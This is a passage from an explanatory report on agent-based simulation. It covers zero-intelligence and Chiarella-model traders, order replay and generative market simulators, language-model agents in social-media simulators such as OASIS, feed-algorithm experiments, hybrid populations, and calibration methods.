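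This suggests that someone testing a market rule may be able to forecast total gains without a good model of traders. But the same is not true of every outcome. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) notes that Gode and Sunder themselves found that profits were further from their predicted distribution among the constrained programs than among people. An exchange therefore could not rely on random traders to forecast which traders would gain from a new rule.

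How prices move also depends on the shapes of the supply and demand curves. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed that the average price in a market of random traders comes close to the predicted price only when supply and demand have similar slopes. *Time Matters* (2021) gives a flat supply curve as a case where random traders fail. To address this problem, Cliff designed a trader called Zero Intelligence Plus, which raises or lowers its profit margin based on which prices others accept. Markets of these traders behaved like human markets in every configuration that Vernon Smith, a pioneer of laboratory markets, had tried with people.

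A more awkward problem for simulators is the rule that each trade wipes the book clean. Gode and Sunder described it as a simplification. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, ran 500 markets of 200 constrained traders with the rule and 500 without it. Average efficiency was 91.0% with it and 49.7% without. Wiping the book gives everyone who made a poor random bid another try, while in the runs without it each trader had only one. Real exchanges keep unfilled orders, but real traders can cancel and try again whenever they like. So a builder who puts random traders on a realistic book must choose how often they try again, and that choice can matter more to efficiency than the rule under test. (The book need not be wiped every time: LiCalzi and colleagues got comparable efficiency from several milder versions.)

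Researchers also disagree about what the experiment proves. Gjerstad and Shachat (2021), in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, take up the objection that a trader who never accepts a loss is already rational in a sense, and that this explains much of the efficiency. Sunder regards the constraint as barely different from the usual market requirement that buyers be able to pay. The table partly supports both sides. The constraint raises efficiency in every market, but traders without it still capture 90% of the gains in two of them.

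Researchers have also used random traders to predict the effect of a rule. Laboratory experiments had found that a price ceiling changes trading even when it lies above the predicted price and so should have no effect. Ladley reports that Gode and Sunder reproduced five of seven such effects with random traders, which suggests that these effects can arise without strategy. But when people traded, the ceiling didn't affect prices if the experimenters introduced it after the market had settled, because by then the traders had learned what price to expect. Exchanges change their rules in markets where people have been trading for years, so a simulator with random traders could predict an effect that doesn't occur.

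Cleverer traders can even make a market less efficient. In a 1990 tournament, 30 programs competed for prizes proportional to their profits. The winner, written by Todd Kaplan, waited while others bargained, then traded when a bid and an offer were close. According to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*, researchers later let profitable strategies spread through the population, and efficiency fell once most traders were copies of Kaplan's program, presumably because few were left to make the first offers. A simulator with a fixed mix of strategies cannot show which mix would last, which is a question for game theory.

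### Fundamental, momentum and noise traders

Most market models give at least some traders a reason to buy or sell. Fundamental traders have an estimate of what an asset is worth, and they buy when the price is below that estimate and sell when the price is above it. Momentum traders, or trend followers, buy after the price rises and sell after it falls. Noise traders stand for everyone else, and the model treats their demand as random.

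Carl Chiarella combined the first two groups in a model in 1992. Majewski, Ciliberti and Bouchaud (2018), in *Co-existence of Trend and Value in Financial Markets*, added noise traders and let the asset's value grow over time. Their version had a flaw: only the value grew, so price and value could drift apart for no reason connected with trading. Kurth, Majewski and Bouchaud (2025), in *Revisiting the Excess Volatility Puzzle Through the Lens of the Chiarella Model*, corrected it. In their version,

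$$
\begin{aligned}
dP_t &= \underbrace{\kappa (V_t - P_t)\,dt}_{\text{fundamental}} + \underbrace{\beta \tanh(\gamma M_t)\,dt}_{\text{momentum}} + g_t\,dt + \underbrace{\sigma_N\, dW^N_t}_{\text{noise}} \\
dV_t &= g_t\,dt + \sigma_V\, dW^V_t \\
dM_t &= \alpha\,(dP_t - g_t\,dt - M_t\,dt)
\end{aligned}
$$

- $P_t$ is the logarithm of the price and $V_t$ the logarithm of the asset's fundamental value.
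- $M_t$ is the trend, an average of past price changes that gives recent ones more weight. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how fast old changes drop out of it.
- $\kappa$ is the strength of the fundamental traders and $\beta$ that of the momentum traders.
- $\gamma$ sets how soon momentum traders reach their limit. The function $\tanh$ never goes above 1 or below −1, so their push on the price never exceeds $\beta$, however strong the trend. This stands for limited budgets and fear of risk.
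- $g_t$ is the slow growth of the asset's value, which momentum traders ignore.
- $\sigma_N$ and $\sigma_V$ are the sizes of the random movements in noise traders' demand and in the value, and $W^N$ and $W^V$ are independent random walks.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the price is about 10% above the value, so that $V - P = -0.10$, and that $\kappa = 0.05$ per month, $\beta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 10$, with no growth or noise. Fundamental traders then push the price down by 0.5% a month. If the trend is a rise of 2% a month, momentum traders push the price up by 0.39%, so it falls by about 0.1%. If the trend is a rise of 5% a month, they push it up by 0.92%, so the price rises by about another 0.4% even though the asset is already overpriced.

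Without noise, the price settles at the value if $\kappa > \alpha(\beta\gamma - 1)$. If momentum traders are strong enough to reverse that inequality, the price swings around the value forever. An extended version adds a term $\kappa_3(V_t - P_t)^3$ to the fundamental traders' demand. These traders then respond weakly to small gaps between price and value, since nobody knows the value exactly, and strongly to large ones.

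The model has no order book. It assumes that the price moves in proportion to the gap between buying and selling, and $\kappa$, $\beta$ and $\sigma_N$ already include the constant of proportionality. To test smaller price steps or a new matching rule, a builder would have to guess how the change would affect those parameters. Kurth and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable over months but say evidence rules it out within a day. Even so, Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues, in *Understanding Intra-day Price Formation Process by Agent-based Financial Market Simulation*, applied the model to minute-by-minute prices of 75 stocks in New York, London and Hong Kong. Using one agent for each of the three groups, they produced price series with realistic statistics. But they estimated each stock's fundamental value from its recorded prices and fed it into the simulation, so part of the realism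 came from the real prices.

These traders respond to each other through the price. A large purchase creates a trend, which brings in momentum traders, and eventually the fundamental traders sell. But a momentum trader who loses money for years keeps following trends with the same $\beta$. Real firms give up on failing strategies quickly. Van Oort and colleagues cite an estimate that short-term strategies stay effective for only three to four months.

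### Market makers

Traders on a real exchange need orders in the book to trade against. Market makers supply them by quoting a price to buy and a slightly higher price to sell, and they earn the difference. *Scalable Agent-Based Modeling for Complex Financial Market Simulations* (Wheeler and Varner, 2023) describes a simulator in which a market maker places a bid below the midpoint between the best bid and offer, and an offer above it. Each quote's distance from the midpoint is a reference spread scaled up or down by a random factor. If the midpoint is 100.00, the reference spread is 0.02 and the random factor increases both distances by half, the market maker bids 99.97 and offers at 100.03.

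The market maker then trades away a random fraction of its accumulated position, cancels its unfilled orders and starts again. If it had owned no shares before selling the 150 at 100.02 in the earlier example, it would now owe 150 shares and would buy some of them back, which could push the price up further. One purchase therefore leads to another, even though the market maker doesn't estimate the company's value.

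Wheeler and Varner added a more capable type of trader that estimates how much trade each quote would attract and sets its quotes to raise profit while limiting risk. They included it to calm the market, which can become too volatile when no trader adjusts to conditions. The other traders in their simulator act mostly at random. Without being fitted to market data, the simulator reproduced several known regularities of real prices, but not all of them.

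### Replayed, rule-based and generated orders

A trading firm testing a strategy, or an exchange testing a rule, needs orders from everyone else in the market. The simplest source is a recording of real orders. ABIDES can replay a day's recorded orders into its simulated order book and let a new agent trade among them.

Suppose the firm's agent buys 250 shares as in the first example, and in the recording another trader sent a market order for 100 shares a second later and paid 100.00. In the replay, the shares at 100.00 have gone, so the simulated exchange fills that order at 100.02. The real trader might have seen the higher price and waited, but the recorded order arrives anyway. Sellers who would have raised their prices don't, because later orders keep the prices people chose in a market without the purchase. A replay therefore captures the new order's mechanical effect on the book but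 not how traders would respond to it. That may be good enough for a small order in a busy share, but it is a poor guide to the effects of a large order or a new rule that affects every trader.

Rule-based agents can react to the simulated price because they check it before choosing each order, but how they react depends on their builder's assumptions. Byrd and colleagues offer a mode in which agents estimate a share's value from noisy observations of its historical prices. If a large purchase pushes the simulated price above the historical one, these agents have a reason to sell, and the price tends to return. If a researcher found that market impact fades in such a simulation, the result would partly reflect the assumption that agents value shares by their historical prices.

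Generative models learn from data how a market reacts to orders, so researchers do not have to write rules for fundamental or momentum traders. A researcher trains a neural network on millions of recorded orders until it can produce a plausible next order, given the recent orders and the state of the book. MarS, which a team at Microsoft introduced in 2024, uses a model trained on individual orders much as language models are trained on words. When a user inserts an order, the model includes it in the history it uses to generate later orders, so the simulated market responds to it.

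A model of this kind learns what usually followed an order, which may differ from what the order caused. Large purchases often come with good news that would have raised the price anyway, so a test order that arrives without news may set off a simulated rise that would not happen in reality. Van Oort and colleagues argue that agents trained to imitate recorded orders tend to repeat what they have seen and perform badly in unfamiliar conditions. They think generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake orders and another tries to spot them, may be better at novelty but still lack what they need to generalise well. Their paper predates MarS, and larger models trained on more data may handle a wider range of conditions. But recorded orders have the same limit as Facebook's old logs when the rule under test is new.

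### Testing the reaction to an inserted order

A researcher can measure an order's impact on price by simulating the same trading day twice, once with the order and once without, and taking the difference in price. Byrd and colleagues point out that this comparison is impossible in a real market, where nobody can both buy a million shares of IBM at ten in the morning and not buy them.

The comparison works only if nothing else differs between the runs, which is hard to ensure when agents act partly at random. If all agents drew from one stream of random numbers, an agent that used an extra number to place the new order would change the numbers received by the agents that drew after it. ABIDES gives each agent its own stream, so the other agents get the same random numbers in both runs and behave differently only if the market around them changes. Small differences in timing can still grow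 over a day, so a careful researcher repeats the comparison with many starting seeds and averages the results.

The test shows that the simulator reacts and measures by how much, but it doesn't show that real traders would react the same way. To check that, researchers need to compare the simulator's output with market records. LOB-Bench, a set of tests from 2025, compares generated and real order data on many statistics, including how prices typically move after particular kinds of event. A generative model that does badly on this measure is unlikely to predict market impact well, but one that does well may still have learned the effect of news along with the effect of orders, because the records contain both.

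### Traders that learn and traders run by a language model

Van Oort and colleagues trained some traders to change their strategy by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that Facebook's scammer bots also use. They distinguish these agents from ones like Zero Intelligence Plus, which adjusts its margin but can't switch to a different kind of strategy. Simulations with learning agents and the detailed network of exchanges produced data that matched known regularities of real markets better than simulations with simple agents did, though such a match is little evidence of how the agents would adapt to a new rule.

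Language models can also act as the traders. The prompt lists a trader's cash and stock, past prices and sometimes a trading style to follow, and the model outputs an order. The builder can describe a new rule in the prompt without writing code for how traders should respond to it.

In 2025 Thomas Henning, Colin Camerer and colleagues tested whether such traders behave like people. They used a laboratory market in which people tend to produce bubbles and crashes even though they know the asset's fundamental value. In some markets every trader ran on the same language model, and in others several models competed. The language models mostly traded near the fundamental value, showed only a weak tendency to form bubbles, and varied less in their strategies than people do. An exchange that tested a rule against bubbles on these traders would see few bubbles and could wrongly conclude that it did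 not need the rule.

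## How language-model agents simulate the spread of information

People on a social network affect each other through what they write, while traders on an exchange do so mainly through prices, which a program can store as numbers. The wording of a post helps determine whether it spreads, and a simulated user that runs on a language model can read the post before deciding whether to share it. A simulation without text provides a baseline for judging how much this could improve a forecast.

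### Cascades with fixed sharing rates

A cascade is the chain of shares that starts from one post. In the independent-cascade model, everyone who shares a post gets one chance to pass it on to each follower, who reshares it with a fixed probability. If no two people share the same followers, the cascade is a branching process, and its average size has a simple formula. Let $n$ be the number of people each share reaches and $p$ the probability that any one of them reshares. Each share leads to $R = np$ further shares on average, so the expected total, counting the original post, is

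$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R} \quad \text{if } R < 1.$$

If each share reaches 50 people and $p$ is 0.015, then $R$ is 0.75 and the expected cascade is 4 shares. If $p$ is 0.019, then $R$ is 0.95 and the expected cascade is 20 shares. A builder who set $p$ to 0.015 when the true value was 0.019 would forecast a cascade one-fifth of the true size. At 0.021, $R$ is above 1, and some cascades would keep growing until they ran out of new people.

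These rates are hard to tell apart by watching individual posts. At the lower rate, 47% of posts get no reshares, compared with 38% at the higher rate. Cascade size also varies widely at a fixed rate. With $p$ at 0.019, the standard deviation is about 86 shares, over four times the average, because most posts die out quickly and a few spread very far. One real cascade is therefore poor evidence of whether a simulator has the right rate.

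The formula also shows how a new feed rule could affect spread. Suppose a platform starts showing each share to 60 people instead of 50, and $p$ stays at 0.015. The mechanical effect is that the average cascade grows from 4 shares to 10. If posters then learn to write posts that people reshare with probability 0.016, the average rises to 25. This behavioural response adds 15 shares, compared with 6 from the mechanical effect.

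Real audiences overlap, so a cascade on a real network usually stays smaller than the formula predicts. Choosing $p$ is the more serious problem for a forecast, because a modeller can estimate the average rate for past posts but not for a new kind of post or a feed that nobody has used yet. Language-model agents each read the post and decide whether to share it, so the modeller does not have to choose $p$. But the simulation still has a sharing rate, and errors in that rate still multiply along the cascade.

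### One turn of a simulated social network

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, present an open-source simulator of X and Reddit that can run up to a million agents. One turn for an agent on the simulated X goes like this:

1. Persona. The agent has the name, self-description and past posts of a real account, or a profile that a language model made up.
2. Follower network. A database records who follows whom. For very large populations, the program starts with 196 real accounts that have many followers, then links generated users to them by shared interests.
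3. Activation. Each agent has 24 numbers that give its chance of being active in each hour of the day. The program uses them to draw which agents act in each three-minute step.
4. Feed. The recommender combines posts from accounts the agent follows, ranked by likes, with posts by strangers that match the agent's interests. Among strangers' posts, it favours new ones and those by authors with many followers.
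5. Memory. The program retrieves posts the agent has seen, what it did about them and the reasons it gave.
6. Prompt. The program sends all this to the language model with a list of permitted actions.
7. Action. The model writes a reason and then names one or more actions. The full list has 21, including reposting, commenting, following, muting and doing nothing.
8. Update. The program records the result. A repost can now appear in other agents' feeds, and a new follow changes what this agent sees later.

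For Reddit, OASIS uses a ranking formula that Reddit has disclosed. A post with $u$ upvotes and $d$ downvotes, submitted at time $t$ in seconds, gets the score

$$h = \log_{10}\big(\max(|u-d|,1)\big) + \text{sign}(u-d)\cdot\frac{t-t_0}{45000},$$

where $t_0$ is a fixed date in 2005. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post with 10 net upvotes ranks level with one that has 100 but is 12.5 hours older. If a post has more downvotes than upvotes, the time term turns negative and the post drops to the bottom.

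Only the choice of action in this loop needs a language model, and the builder has a lot of influence over that choice too. The OASIS prompt describes doing nothing with the words "Most of the time, you just don't feel like reposting or liking a post". That sentence keeps agents from sharing everything they see, so it helps determine how often they share. It plausibly describes most users, but a builder who wanted a particular sharing rate would need to check what the agents do, since small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's behaviour.

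A feed formula can also build in part of the result. In Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, agents hold opinions on a scale from −3 to 3, and part of each post's score is

$$1 - \frac{|x_{\text{reader}} - x_{\text{author}}|}{6}.$$

If a simulated feed favors posts by an agreement score, which is 1 when reader and author agree and 0 when their opinions are at opposite ends of the scale, agents will see more posts they agree with, even if they have no preference for them. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) argue that the parts of most simulators are so intertwined that researchers can't tell which part produced a result. They propose a design that lets researchers change the feed, the memory or the activity schedule while keeping everything else fixed.

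### Comparing OASIS with real cascades

Yang and colleagues tested OASIS on 198 real cascades from two collections of Twitter rumours. They gave the agents the profiles, follower links, earlier posts and activity patterns of real users, and ran them on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They then compared three measures with the record:

- Size is the number of users who took part.
- Depth is the length of the longest chain from the original post.
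- Breadth is the largest number of users at any one distance from the original post.

If three people share a post directly, one of their followers reshares it, and then one of that person's followers does too, the cascade has a size of 6 (including the author), a depth of 3 and a breadth of 3.

The simulated curves differed from the real ones by about 30% overall, measured by normalised root-mean-square error. On average, the simulated cascades showed no clear bias in size or breadth, but they were too shallow. Yang and colleagues suggest that their recommender copies the reach of very popular accounts well but handles users who pass posts between communities less well. A builder who used this simulator to test a limit on long resharing chains would probably underestimate the limit's effect, because the simulator produces too few of these chains.

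An error of 30% is surprisingly small for such a sensitive process. In the branching example, a sharing rate 2% too low would shrink an average cascade of 20 shares by more than a quarter. The choice of users probably contributed to the good match. The rumour collections record the people who took part in each cascade, and the 100 to 700 agents in each run appear to represent those people. If so, the simulation did not have to identify the few hundred people who would spread a post from the millions who would ignore it. A forecast for a new post would have to identify them and also cover the many posts that hardly spread.

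It is also unclear how much of the match comes from the language model. Yang and colleagues repeated the test on 28 of the cascades with parts of the simulator removed or changed. Without the recommender, most cascades ended early, after one popular account had reached its own followers. When every agent was active in every step, the simulation no longer followed the real curves well. Both parts could run just as well with agents that reshare at a fixed rate. The researchers tried other language models but didn't replace the agents with an independent-cascade rule, which would have shown how much the match improved because the agents read the posts.

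In another test, Yang and colleagues gave some comments on the simulated Reddit an initial like or dislike and compared the final scores with those from an experiment on people. Agents and people gave similar scores after an initial like, but after an initial dislike, people tended to compensate with more likes, while agents followed the dislike. Part of the difference could come from the ranking, since one dislike is enough to send an item to the bottom under the formula above. If agents follow other users' dislikes more than people do, a simulator would overestimate how much a visible dislike button reduces the spread of a post.

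Their largest simulation compared true and false news among a million ordinary agents and 196 popular ones. The researchers took four real news stories, wrote a false version of each, and had the same popular account post both. In all four pairs, agents wrote more posts related to the false version. The result agrees with the common view that false news attracts more attention, but four pairs is a small sample, and the researchers' false stories may have been more striking. The program counted a post as related if it used similar words, so it would count posts that debunked a false story as well as posts that repeated it.

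### Agents that are too agreeable

Safety training makes language models more helpful and polite than many social-media users. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, warn that simulated users may therefore avoid conflicts that real users would get into, leading researchers to conclude that a harmful outcome is unlikely. They also point to evidence that language models tend towards an "average persona", with a narrower range of opinions and choices than people have.

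OASIS gives some support to the worry about safety training. Its agents discussed whether a fictional writer should risk writing a great novel or keep producing ordinary ones. They began with cautious views and grew more cautious as they talked. The shift was stronger with a version of Llama whose safety training had been removed. Another language model judged which answers were more extreme, and the study had no human discussion of the same question for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that safety training affects the outcome, but it doesn't show which version behaves more like people.

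Bin Tareaf ran 991 simulations of 100 agents each and varied the agents' personalities. Societies with more varied personalities held a wider range of opinions but split less into separate camps. If real users differ more than language-model agents do, a simulator could show too narrow a range of opinions and too much division into camps, and a builder might choose a feed that addresses the wrong problem.

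### Testing feed algorithms

Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to compare feeds in this way. They based 500 personas on Twitter users who had answered the 2020 American National Election Study, a large survey of voters, and ran the agents on GPT-3.5. Agents picked real news stories from 1 July 2020 to share with a comment, and then liked and commented on each other's posts for roughly a simulated day. The researchers tried three feeds:

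- The followed-accounts feed showed the most liked and commented posts from the 30 accounts that each agent followed, which tended to share its politics.
- The open feed ranked posts the same way but drew them from everyone.
- The bridging feed also drew on everyone, but ranked each post by its likes from the party opposed to its author.

The followed-accounts feed produced little conversation between the parties. The open feed produced more conversation but also more toxic language, as scored by an automatic classifier. The bridging feed increased contact between the parties and lowered toxicity. Törnberg and colleagues called the evidence tentative and said they wanted to explore possible outcomes, not recreate real conversations.

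The bridging result would carry over to a real platform only if people liked their opponents' posts about as readily as the GPT-3.5 agents did, and kept using likes the same way once likes determined whose posts were seen. A political campaign could, for example, have supporters register with the other party and like the campaign's posts. The agents had no stake in how widely their posts spread, so they had no reason to try this, and one simulated day would have left them little time to learn it.

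In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) let the follower network grow during the simulation. They again took 500 personas from the election survey, this time using GPT-4o-mini to play them. In each of 10,000 steps, the program picked a random agent, which could write a post about a news headline, repost something or follow another user. The agent saw five posts from accounts it followed and five from strangers. When choosing the strangers' posts, the program favoured those with many reposts.

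Over five runs, the network developed three problems that researchers often describe on real platforms. Agents mostly followed members of their own party. Larooij and Törnberg measure this with the E–I index, which is the share of links between groups minus the share within them. The average was −0.84, so about 8% of links crossed party lines. Attention was also very unequal. The top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers, and 10% of posts got 90% of the reposts. Users who were more partisan also had slightly more followers, but the correlation averaged only 0.11 and was 0.01 in one run.

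Larooij and Törnberg then tested six changes, each more extreme than a company would likely adopt. The table shows averages over five runs.

| | Followers of most-followed user | Reposts of most-reposted post | Average reposts per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 203 | 243 | 1.1 |
| Newest posts first | 56 | 57 | 1.1 |
| Favour less-reposted posts | 132 | 121 | 1.2 |
| Favour the other party's posts | 188 | 181 | 1.1 |
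| Favour empathetic, reasoned posts | 168 | 180 | 1.1 |
| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | 169 | 1.4 |
| Hide biographies | 192 | 200 | 1.0 |

Showing the newest posts first spread attention much more evenly, but it strengthened the association between partisanship and influence. Favouring empathetic and reasoned posts weakened that association and raised the share of links across party lines to about 13%, but it made attention slightly more unequal. Showing agents more posts from the other party changed little, because they kept engaging with their own side.

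The researchers conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms and may be built into networks that grow through reposting. When an agent reposts something, its followers discover the author and may follow them, which gives the author's next post a larger audience. But the unmodified simulation filled half of each timeline with popular posts from strangers. When a chronological feed replaced this ranking, the Gini coefficient for followers (0 if everyone has the same number, 1 if one person has them all) fell from 0.83 to 0.51, so popularity ranking caused much of the inequality in this simulation. The researchers' conclusion is better supported for political sorting, which the chronological feed didn't reduce.

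The last column of the table shows a limit on what this model can forecast. In the unmodified version, agents reposted on 52.5% of their turns and wrote a post on 47.4%, so they almost never just read. The average number of reposts per post is just the ratio of these two figures. A feed change in this model mostly moves reposts from one post to another, so the model can't show whether people would share more or less overall.

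Larooij and Törnberg regard their results as upper bounds on what such changes could achieve, because they tested extreme versions and ignored whether users would enjoy them. That would be right if posters kept writing the same kind of thing. But if a platform rewarded empathetic posts, publishers and politicians would have a reason to write more of them, or to learn what the scoring software wrongly rates as empathetic. The real effect on what people read could then be larger than the simulated one or go in the opposite direction. For the results to hold on a real platform, posters would have to ignore the rewards, as the agents do, and users who disliked the new feed would have to stay. Larooij and Törnberg note that chronological feeds often reduce how much people use a platform.

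### Hybrid populations

Most platform users rarely post, so running a language model for each of them costs a lot and adds little. A hybrid population uses language models for a small core of influential users and simple rules for everyone else. In *SOCIOVERSE2*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt HiSim, a hybrid simulator from 2024. It models 1,000 people who tweeted about MeToo, the end of *Roe v. Wade* or Black Lives Matter. In each case, it uses language models to play the 300 most influential and active people and represents the attitudes of the other 700 as numbers.

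The ordinary users follow one of five classic rules of opinion change. Under a bounded-confidence rule, for example, a user's attitude moves towards someone else's only if the two are already fairly close. The program gives each core user a double among the ordinary users. Whenever the core user posts, the program scores the message's stance and gives the double that attitude. The double then influences other ordinary users through the rule, but ordinary users never influence core users.

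The HiSim researchers fitted the rules to one week of each movement and tested them on another week, in 14 steps of 12 hours. The table shows the correlation between simulated and real average attitudes in the test week. Relative agreement and Lorenz are two of the five rules.

| | MeToo | *Roe v. Wade* | Black Lives Matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best version with rules only | 0.483 | 0.733 | 0.448 |
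| Hybrid with relative agreement | 0.724 | 0.427 | 0.605 |
| Hybrid with Lorenz | 0.610 | 0.758 | 0.506 |

Adding the core improved the correlation for every rule and every movement, 15 comparisons in all. This is fairly good evidence that influential users' messages carry information that the rules leave out. However, no single rule was best for all three movements, and the wrong choice can lower the correlation by more than the core raises it. For *Roe v. Wade*, the hybrid with relative agreement did much worse than the best version with no language model. A forecaster would have to choose the rule before seeing the outcome, and would not have the real news that the program fed the agents at the right moments, such as a report of arrests at a protest.

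The core users simulated individuals less well than their accuracy suggests. For MeToo, they took the same stance as the real person 96.8% of the time, but their F1 score, which also reflects how well they identified rarer stances, was 0.34. If that score is a plain average over the three stances, always choosing the most common stance would score about 0.33. The agents may therefore have matched the majority view without being able to identify the people who disagreed with it.

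Fixing the core is also risky when the rule under test changes who has influence. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, the chronological feed cut the most-followed user's audience by almost three-quarters. A hybrid that chose its core from data on the old feed would use its most detailed modelling for users who might no longer have much influence, and a simple rule for newly influential ones.

### Language models in place of classic rules

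Zhang and colleagues also tested whether language models can replace the rules in ten classic agent-based models, including Schelling's segregation model and a model of how rumours spread. Each agent received the same information as under the original rule and chose from the same actions. They scored how closely each run matched the average outcome of the rule-based version, with 1 for a perfect match. Because the rules involve chance, separate runs of the rule-based version scored 0.911 rather than 1. GPT-4o scored 0.898, DeepSeek-V3 0.900 and Qwen3-235B 0.885.

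The models did worse on tasks that need exact calculation, such as a prisoner's dilemma tournament, where each strategy has to be followed exactly, and flocking, where small errors in direction add up. In Schelling's model, they reached the usual result, with everyone satisfied after 12 steps, or after 18 when the prompt mentioned moving costs and patience. Changing the prompt could therefore make a forecast of when a population reaches its final state wrong, even if the forecast of that state is still right.

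These scores show that language models can act out well-known theories, which falls far short of predicting how people behave. Tang and Törnberg (2026) point out in *Beyond Black-Box Agents* that a language model's training data may include descriptions of Schelling's model, so the language model may reproduce the familiar result from memorized text. They suggest having the language model write the agents' rules before the simulation starts, so that researchers can inspect and correct them. These rules take very little computation to run, and a reader can see what they assume about a new feed. But agents that follow them can no longer respond to the wording of a post, which was the original reason for using language models.

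### Cost and the time step

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes large simulations as a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and how accurately each one behaves. OASIS saves the most computation by leaving most agents inactive at each step. In the million-agent run, ordinary agents had a 1% chance of acting in each of 60 steps, so they took about 600,000 turns in total, compared with 60 million if every agent had acted in every step. The run still occupied 24 high-end graphics processors for up to a week. Each step represented three minutes, so the run simulated three hours.

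Using fewer agents takes less computation but can miss an effect. When Yang and colleagues showed agents posts with false claims, an initial dislike made no visible difference among 100 agents but led to clearly more disagreement in the comments among 10,000. The larger simulation took 15 minutes per step on four processors, and the smaller one took 20 seconds. A hybrid avoids much of this computation because only its core users need a language model. With 300 core users over 14 steps, it needs at most 4,200 language-model decisions, however many ordinary users the builder adds.

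Longer steps also save money, but they can distort how information spreads. If agents see new posts only at the start of a step, a post can move just one link per step. It could travel 14 links in a week with 12-hour steps, or 20 links in an hour with three-minute steps. HiSim's long steps are reasonable for following a movement's average attitude over a week, but they are too long to forecast a rumour that peaks in an afternoon.

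A builder who changes the length of a time step must also adjust the settings that depend on it. An agent with a 1% chance of acting every three minutes acts about once every five hours. If the builder shortens the step to one minute and leaves the chance at 1%, the agent acts three times as often. Step length can also change how far back an agent remembers. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) use OASIS to compare ways of promoting news, and let agents remember their last five steps. Those five steps would cover 15 minutes if each step lasted three minutes, and two and a half days if each lasted 12 hours.

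The computation required also limits how often researchers can repeat a run. Larooij and Törnberg needed several hours for each run of 500 agents and did five runs per condition. That may be enough for stable measures such as the Gini coefficient for followers, which ranged only from 0.82 to 0.84 across the unmodified runs. Cascade sizes vary far more, so in the branching example with an average of 20 shares, a researcher would need about 1,900 simulated cascades to reduce the standard error of the average to 2 shares.

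## Fitting a simulator to data

A builder who fits a simulator to data has to run it hundreds or thousands of times with different settings, so the cost of one run matters even more than it does in a forecast. Calibration means choosing a simulator's parameters so that its output matches observed data. Builders can read some parameters straight from records, such as the hours when each user is active. For the ones that nobody can observe, such as how strongly traders follow a trend, they usually go through a loop:

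1. Choose summary statistics, such as the volatility of prices or the average size of a cascade, and measure them in the real data.
2. Pick values for the parameters and run the simulator.
3. Compute the same statistics from the output and measure their distance from the real ones.
4. Change the parameters to reduce the distance, and repeat until it stops falling.

### The simulated method of moments

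Economists often measure the distance with the simulated method of moments. ("Moments" here means the summary statistics.) Platt and Gebbie (2016), in *The Problem of Calibrating an Agent-Based Model of High-Frequency Trading*, used it to fit a simulated order book to about a week of one-minute prices for the mining company Anglo American on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange. The method looks for the parameters that minimise

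$$f(\theta) = G(\theta)^{\top}\, W\, G(\theta), \qquad G(\theta) = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\big(m^s_i(\theta) - m^e\big).$$

- $\theta$ is the list of parameter values under trial.
- $m^e$ is the list of statistics from the real data. Platt and Gebbie used five: the mean, the standard deviation, the kurtosis (which reflects how common extreme values are), the Hurst exponent (which reflects how price movements grow over longer periods), and a score for the gap between the real and simulated distributions.
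- $m^s_i(\theta)$ is the same list from simulation run $i$, and $I$ is the number of runs.
- $G(\theta)$ is therefore the average error in each statistic, and $\top$ turns that column of errors into a row so that the product is a single number.
- $W$ is a table of weights, the inverse of the covariance matrix of $m^e$. It gives more weight to statistics that the data pin down precisely.

Platt and Gebbie joined random 100-minute blocks of the real series into 10,000 artificial series and set the weights by how much each statistic varied among them. If the statistics vary independently, $f$ is the sum of the squared errors, each divided by its statistic's variance. For example, an error of 0.01 in a mean with a standard error of 0.005 adds 4 to $f$, while an error of 1 in a kurtosis with a standard error of 2 adds 0.25. $f$ can therefore be small even when a statistic with high variance fits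 poorly. Platt and Gebbie's best settings matched the mean and standard deviation but gave a kurtosis of about 2 to 2.7, compared with 1.24 in the data.

Simulation noise makes the minimum hard to find. The same parameters give a different distance each time, so a search can settle on a setting that scored well by chance. Averaging over more runs reduces the noise, but halving it takes four times as many runs. Platt and Gebbie were limited to five runs per setting, and one search still took 7 to 10 hours on a workstation with 32 parallel workers. Reusing the same random numbers, as ABIDES does, removes only some of the noise, because a tiny parameter change can still alter which two orders trade.

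The distance therefore has many local minima, settings that are better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Platt and Gebbie tried two search methods that can sometimes escape them. One keeps a small group of settings and repeatedly replaces the worst, occasionally accepting a replacement that is slightly worse. The other, a genetic algorithm, keeps a larger population, combines the good settings and makes random changes.

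### Predicting the distance with a surrogate

A surrogate is a cheap statistical model that predicts the distance for a setting without running the simulator. Gao and colleagues used one to fit the Chiarella model to minute-by-minute prices, one stock and one trading day at a time. Their distance is a plain sum of four parts:

$$D(\theta) = KS + \Delta V + \Delta ACF_1 + \Delta ACF_2$$

$KS$ is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of real and simulated returns, and $\Delta V$ is the difference in their volatility. $\Delta ACF_1$ is the average difference in how strongly returns correlate with later returns. $\Delta ACF_2$ is the same for squared returns, and it measures whether large price moves follow other large moves as often in the simulation as in the real market.

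The procedure works like this:

1. The program spreads 16,384 candidate settings evenly over the possible values of three parameters: the strengths of the fundamental traders ($\kappa$), the momentum traders ($\beta$) and the noise traders ($\sigma_N$).
2. It runs the simulator on 2,000 of them, chosen at random, and records each distance.
3. It trains XGBoost, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, to predict the distance from the three parameters.
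4. It uses XGBoost to predict the distance for every remaining candidate. Then it runs the simulator on the 200 with the lowest predictions and on 100 random ones.
5. It adds these 300 results to the training data and goes back to step 3.

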